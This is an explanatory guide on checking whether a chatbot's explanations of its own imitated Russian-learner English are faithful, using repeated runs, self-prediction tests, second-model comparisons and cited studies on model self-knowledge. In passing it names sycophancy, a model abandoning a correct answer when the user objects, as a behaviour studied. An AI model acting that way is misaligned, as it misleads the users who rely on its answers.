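The number of runs matters because the rate of missing articles varies from one email to the next. If it varies with a standard deviation of 15 percentage points, the uncertainty (standard error) in the difference between two versions, with n emails each, is:

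standard error = 15 × √(2/n)

This is about 9.5 points for five emails per version and three points for 50. A difference should be at least twice this size before anyone takes it seriously, so detecting a gap of about 20 points takes five emails per version, and a gap of six points takes about 50.

The user should also run a reworded request that still says "Russian", to see how much the wording alone changes the rate.

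### Ask for a prediction first

In a new chat, the user can describe the request and ask the model to predict how many of every ten articles it would leave out, and whether it would write "depends from". The user then compares the predictions with the 50 Russian emails. Because the model has to predict first, it can't find the missing articles by rereading the email. The chat has to be separate because otherwise the model could use its prediction as a plan.

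If the model predicts that it would drop nearly every article but drops six in ten on average, it doesn't know its own habit well. Its explanation, "I dropped the articles throughout", may then come from a general idea of Russian speakers' English. A correct prediction is harder to interpret, because the model may know how chatbots usually imitate Russians.

*Strangers to Themselves* offers a simple control: asking the same question about AI models in general. The researchers tested 12 model versions on nine kinds of behaviour, such as abandoning a correct answer when the user objects. The models predicted how often they would show a behaviour in different situations, and the researchers correlated these predictions with what the models did. The correlation was only 0.04 when the models had a description of the situation, and 0.24 when they saw the exact test questions. With the exact questions,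 predictions about "capable AI agents in general" matched a model's behaviour about as well (0.28), and other models' predictions about themselves matched it at least as well (0.35).

None of these tests involved style, but the same control would work for the email. The model's prediction about itself doesn't show self-knowledge if it is no better than its prediction about chatbots in general.

The control is useful only if chatbots differ. *Strangers to Themselves* estimates how much of a model's behaviour is specific to it:

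model-specific share = 1 − (r/c)²

If a model's behaviour has a correlation of 0.90 with the average behaviour of other models, and noise in the measurements limits the highest possible correlation to 0.95, only about 10% of the variation is specific to the model. If every chatbot drops articles when imitating Russian and Japanese speakers and keeps them when imitating Spanish speakers, a model can predict its own behaviour without knowing anything specific to itself. A question about a habit that varies between chatbots, perhaps writing "depends from", would be a better test.

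When given only a description of the situations, the models did better at choosing which of two would produce more of a behaviour (0.22) than at estimating rates (0.04). Asking "Would you drop more articles as a Russian speaker or as a Spanish speaker?" may therefore get a better answer than asking for a percentage. Even a correct prediction doesn't show why the model behaves that way.

### Ask a second model

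The user can also check the claim about cause by giving a different chatbot the request and the email, without the first chatbot's explanation, and asking why the writer left out the articles. If it also answers "because Russian has no articles", an outsider could have guessed the first chatbot's explanation. The explanation could still be true, but two chatbots can also agree on a false one if both learned it from the same textbooks.

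If the explanations differ, the user needs a way to tell which is better. Mayne and colleagues measure how much an explanation helps someone predict the model's behaviour on a similar question. A predictor, which in their study is another language model, guesses once without the explanation and once with it:

gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

For the email, the predictor could guess whether the model will write "depends from" when the request names Japanese, Spanish or Polish. If the predictor is right 60% of the time without an explanation and 70% with one, the gain is 0.10/0.40, or 25%. The user can compare the gain from the writer's explanation with the gain from the second model's.

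Mayne and colleagues did this with 18 models and 7,000 pairs of similar questions, most about predicting facts such as whether a patient has heart disease. The models' explanations of their own answers gave gains of 11% to 37%. These explanations helped more than those by other models that had given the same answer, even when the other models were stronger. This is some of the best evidence in favour of self-explanations. But about 5% to 15% of the explanations, depending on the model, led all five predictors to the wrong answer.

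*Strangers to Themselves* suggests the opposite. A model given a record of its own past behaviour predicted the rest of its behaviour less well than an outside model given the same record (0.19 against 0.28). The two studies may conflict because their tasks differed. Mayne and colleagues' models explained single decisions based on a short list of facts, while the models in *Strangers to Themselves* estimated rates across many situations. The claim about the missing articles partly resembles both tasks.

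If the second model's explanation is as good as the writer's or better, the user has no reason to trust the writer's more. If the writer's explanation is better, that still doesn't prove the writer observed its own choices. Proving that would require comparing the writer with a nearly identical model, as Song and colleagues recommend, and users of commercial chatbots rarely have one.

### Both abilities on the same texts

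No published study seems to have run checks like these on a model's explanations of its own writing in learner English or dialect. *RILEC* tested the same chatbots on producing and labelling Russian-style errors, but used different sentences for the two tasks.

The closest study is probably *ICLEF* (2023), which is about formality. In its task, a model lists the informal features of a sentence, rewrites it formally, and then lists the formal features of the new version. For example, "I would throw them out asap!" becomes "I would dispose of them promptly". The explanation identifies "asap" as an abbreviation from text messages and "promptly" as more sophisticated vocabulary. The model therefore writes in a requested style and explains the same text, but its explanations describe features of the sentences, not what caused it to choose those words.

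A study of the email's style could combine the two approaches by having the same model write several hundred emails in the styles of writers with different first languages and explain each one. Linguists would check the features and the claims about language background, and the swaps would test the claims about cause.

### What a user can do in a few minutes

A user can count the articles, check that every quoted phrase is in the text, and look up each claim about Russian in a grammar. For the email, these checks are enough to reject "throughout" and "Russian has no future tense", and to accept the claim about prepositions. In another few minutes, the user can run the Russian and Japanese requests five times each. So few runs will reveal only large differences, but they may show that "depends from" turns up whichever language the request names.

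The user shouldn't rely on the claim about avoidance without the 20 plain versions, or on the claim about cause without dozens of runs for each language. If the purpose is to make a worksheet, these claims may not matter, and the user can delete them.

A teacher who knows Russian learners well can judge whether the mistakes are plausible together, which counting them separately can't show. For a passage in African American English, the user can count features in the same way, but should ask someone who speaks the dialect whether each one fits its sentence and whether the passage sounds like a caricature.
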